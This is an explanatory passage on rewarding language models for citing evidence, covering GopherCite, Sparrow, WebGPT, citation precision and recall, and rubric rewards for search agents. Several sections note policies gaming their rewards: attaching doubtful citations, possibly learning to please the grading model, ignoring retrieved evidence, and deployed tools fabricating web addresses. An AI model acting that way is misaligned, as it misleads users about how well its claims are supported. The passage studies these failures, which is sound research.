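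GopherCite could also decline to answer when the reward model's score fell below a threshold. When it declined 30% of the questions, the share of good answers among the rest rose from 80% to about 90% on the short questions and from 67% to about 80% on ELI5. Out of 100 short questions, bad answers fell from 20 to about 7, but good answers also fell from 80 to about 63. Out of 100 ELI5 questions, bad answers fell from 33 to 14 and good ones from 67 to 56.

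One threshold worked for every question, which is a little surprising because comparisons alone leave the zero point of the score arbitrary for each prompt. Training the same network to predict whether an answer was supported and plausible may have helped, because that judgement doesn't depend on the other answer in the pair.

### Sparrow

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) extended the method to conversations with Sparrow, a 70-billion-parameter model. Raters chose among four replies, two of which drew on a search result shown beside the reply.

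The researchers also collected judgements on 23 rules, such as not making threats and not giving financial advice. People tried to make the model break a particular rule and then reported whether it had. The researchers trained a second reward model to predict these reports and, when training the main model, added its average score to the preference score. Raters agreed more when asked about specific rules (0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement) than when asked one general question about harm (0.37). But the rules about correctness were meant for statements raters might otherwise overlook, such as the model claiming to have a body. For ordinary facts, training relied on the preference score.

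When Sparrow gave evidence for a factual reply, raters found the reply supported and plausible 78% of the time. A prompted model without this training reached 71% when the same reward models picked the best of eight replies. Sparrow also agreed with raters about 90% of the time on whether a reply needed evidence.

### Approval, support and truth

The three projects measured different things, and only some of their results concern truth.

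| System | Raters' approval | Support from the cited text | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Preferred to human answers 56% of the time | Not reported | 75% on TruthfulQA |
| GopherCite | Preferred to human answers 50% (short) and 43% (ELI5) of the time | 80% (short), 67% (ELI5) | 22% on TruthfulQA |
| Sparrow | Trustworthy in about 70% of conversations | 78% | About 80% in 100 conversations, as judged by the researchers |

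GopherCite shows that an answer can be supported by quoted evidence without being true. On TruthfulQA, raters found 59.3% of its answers supported and plausible, but only 22.4% true. The original model, answering without any evidence, gave true answers 31.0% of the time, partly because it gave more uninformative ones. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite replied "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues point out that it could not have quoted support for a true answer, because no page in the search results states that the drink doesn't make people grow wings.

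WebGPT did much better on the same test. Its raters were told to consider how reliable the sources were, while GopherCite accepted whatever Google returned. WebGPT could also combine several quotations. However, the two systems started from different models and the researchers graded them differently, so the results don't show how much considering source reliability helped.

### Citation precision and recall

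Later researchers scored the citations directly. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark with automatic measures of citation quality. Two of them are:

citation recall = sentences supported by their citations / all sentences

citation precision = citations that help support their sentence / all citations

*Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) combines them into one score:

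F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an answer about the imaginary botanist makes four claims, one per sentence, with three citations.

| Claim | Citation | What the source contains |
|---|---|---|
| She was a botanist | University page | The same claim |
| She was born in 1902 | Parish register | The year 1912 |
| She wrote a field guide to mosses | Library catalogue | An entry for the book |
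| She won the Nordic Botany Medal | None | – |

The citations support two of the four claims, so recall is 50%. Two of the three citations support their claims, so precision is 67%, and F1 is 57%. Removing the invented medal raises recall to 67% and leaves precision unchanged. Removing the wrong birth year as well brings all three scores to 100%.

Like the share of supported claims, these scores can reach 100% for a very short or irrelevant answer, so a reward needs a separate term that rewards answering the question. Neither measure checks whether the source is right.

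### Training on citation scores

In *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) used these two measures as rewards, with a third for including the expected information. The model they trained, Llama 2 7B, read five retrieved passages and cited them by number. They first trained it to imitate ChatGPT's answers, then fine-tuned it on its own best answers, which they built sentence by sentence using the rewards, and finally applied PPO.

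Each reward had a weight of 0.2. A sentence gained 0.2 if its citation supported it and lost 0.2 if not, and the citation gained or lost another 0.2. A sentence with one citation therefore gained or lost 0.4, while an uncited sentence lost 0.2. Leaving aside the reward for expected information, adding a cited sentence increases the total reward on average when the citation has more than a 50% chance of supporting it. But if the policy is going to make the claim anyway, citing a passage yields more reward on average than citing nothing whenever that chance is above 25%. So the reward can discourage doubtful claims, but it can also encourage the policy to add doubtful citations to the claims it does make.

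To test whether the placement of the rewards mattered, the researchers also trained a policy on their sum, given once for the whole answer.

| Training | ASQA, recall | ASQA, precision | ELI5, recall | ELI5, precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 74.8 | 68.0 | 49.7 | 45.7 |
| One summed reward | 74.9 | 69.4 | 55.6 | 50.6 |
| Separate rewards | 77.8 | 76.3 | 60.9 | 60.2 |

ASQA's questions are ambiguous and need several short answers. Separate rewards worked better on both sets, as they did for marked errors. On a third set, whose answers are lists, citation recall stayed below 20%. The same type of checking model supplied the rewards and graded the results, so the policy may also have learnt to get high scores from that model.

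On ExpertQA, a set of specialist questions not used in training, separate rewards improved citation support much more than factual accuracy. The share of sentences supported by their citations rose from 51.3% after imitation to 66.1% with separate rewards, while the share of claims that FActScore rated as factual rose only from 83.5% to 83.8%. The policy trained with separate rewards wrote 14% fewer sentences, so it probably made fewer false claims in total.

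### Citation quality as a preference

*RAG-Reward* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) returned to comparing pairs of answers, but with an AI judge, OpenAI's o3-mini. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from retrieved text. The judge compared the answers on invented content, completeness and wordiness, and for web questions also on whether they referred to their sources. It then picked an overall winner, with instructions to give more weight to invented content and completeness.

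The researchers trained an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model on 35,000 of these choices. It agreed with o3-mini on 84.3% of new pairs, while the best existing reward model they tested agreed on 75.9%. They then fine-tuned two small policies on the best of 16 answers to each prompt. The trained policies beat their starting models in 68.4% and 65.6% of the judge's comparisons. People preferred the better policy in 66% of 150 comparisons.

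The smallest gains were on the web questions, the only ones where answers were judged on whether they cited sources. *RAG-Reward* doesn't report a separate rate of invented content, and an answer could equally have won because it was shorter or more complete. The judge assessed each criterion separately, but the reward model was trained only on which answer won.

### Rewards for search and research agents

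Search agents choose their own queries and pages, so they have more opportunities to lose track of the evidence. Many learn from a reward for the final answer alone. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) found that, on medical questions, such a reward can lead a model to retrieve evidence and then ignore it, guessing from memory.

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, reward the steps as well. Suppose a question asks where the author of a certain field guide studied. A language model turns the question into a rubric, with one item saying that some person wrote the guide and another that this person studied at some university. An item counts only if:

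- the agent names the person and any other missing entity in its final response
- the pages it cites support the completed statement
- other supported items, if needed, link the statement to the final answer

The reward is then

reward = (1 − α) · c + α · c · s

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s is the share of items that count, divided by the highest share in the group. The main experiments used α = 0.3. A right answer with the best evidence in its group earns 1, and one with half as many supported items earns 0.85. A lucky guess with no supported items earns 0.7 if another answer in the group has some.

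A wrong answer gets a reward of 0 whatever it cites, and so does an abstention. This reward favors well-supported right answers over lucky ones but, like an ordinary binary reward, doesn't encourage abstaining.

The citation rubric did improve accuracy. For an agent with 30 billion parameters, the average score on four sets of difficult search questions was 37.6% after imitation, 37.0% after reinforcement learning with a reward for the final answer alone, and 43.0% with the citation rubric. For a 4-billion-parameter agent, the scores were 30.3%, 28.7% and 36.6%. These scores measure how many answers were right, so they don't show how many unsupported statements remained.

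Developers also have to stop agents from citing everything they find. The method in *Chaining the Evidence* reads at most 20 cited addresses per response. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang and colleagues reward an agent when its cited documents contain every fact needed for the answer, and subtract up to one point for irrelevant citations.

The effect of a citation reward depends on its formula. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for research agents that write long reports, sets the reward to 0.6 × F1 + 0.4 × a formatting score. If the formatting score also runs from 0 to 1, the answer about the botanist would earn 0.74 with perfect formatting, and perfectly formatted citations that supported nothing would still earn 0.4. The instructions also let the judge call a statement fully supported when its source supports most of it, so one invented detail might get through.

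It isn't clear how long such a reward is needed. *DR Tulu* (2025) trained a research agent with a citation reward for 650 steps, then continued training with and without it for another 650. The average score on four tests of long answers was 60.6 with the reward and 61.2 without it. The agent may already have learnt to cite during the first 650 steps, and an average of overall quality could hide a change in citation accuracy.

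### How cited answers still fail

Huang and colleagues examined 30 answers from their trained policy, and the percentages they report correspond to 19 citation errors. The most common error, with 12 cases, was distorting what the passages said. In six cases the policy cited irrelevant passages, and in one it cited the wrong passage for a correct claim. A verifier can catch such errors if it compares each sentence with its own citation. *Chaining the Evidence* checks each rubric item against all the cited pages together, so it would miss the error when a true claim is linked to the wrong page.

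An exact quotation can also mislead. Menick and colleagues give the example of an answer that cites one study without mentioning that several others failed to replicate it. Their reward model couldn't have detected the omission, because the quotation was the only evidence it received. Nakano and colleagues warn that their training rewards a model for choosing references that raters will find convincing, even if those references don't fairly represent the evidence. Both groups suggest using a second model to look for evidence against the claim.

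A cited source can be wrong. WebGPT relied on an unreliable page when it told one questioner that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought". A list of approved sites would help only partly, since even good sources contain errors and no list covers every subject. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) trains reward models on judgements that also consider how the answer handles conflicts between sources and whether the sources are independent, so ten websites repeating one press release should count as a single source.

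Penalising uncited claims also discourages true statements that have no convenient source. Menick and colleagues give the example that no US president was ever an AI researcher. Supporting this would take a list of every president's occupations, so a policy that had to quote one passage would score better by leaving the claim out.

Invented references are easier to prevent when the software controls the citation. GopherCite could copy only from real pages, and Huang and colleagues' policy cited numbered passages it was given. *Chaining the Evidence* takes the text of cited pages from the agent's browsing record, so an invented address adds no support. A chat model that writes titles and web addresses as ordinary text has none of these safeguards.

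### Citations in deployed tools

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), people checked the citations of four AI search engines. On average, 74.5% of citations supported the statements they were attached to. Citations fully supported only 58.7% of statements from Bing Chat and 67.6% from NeevaAI.

Newer tools search more widely and write much longer reports, but they still cite sources that don't exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that 3–13% of the web addresses cited by commercial models and research agents were fabricated. According to the paper, most tests of research agents check whether a cited page supports the claim, but not whether the page exists. In one such test, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In another, based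 on real requests to the search company Perplexity, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality.

*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) measured working links, relevance and factual accuracy separately. For the strongest models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of the cited pages were relevant, but only 39–77% of citations were factually accurate. A reward that checked only for working links to relevant pages would have scored most of these citations highly. These results date from spring 2026, and newer models may do better.
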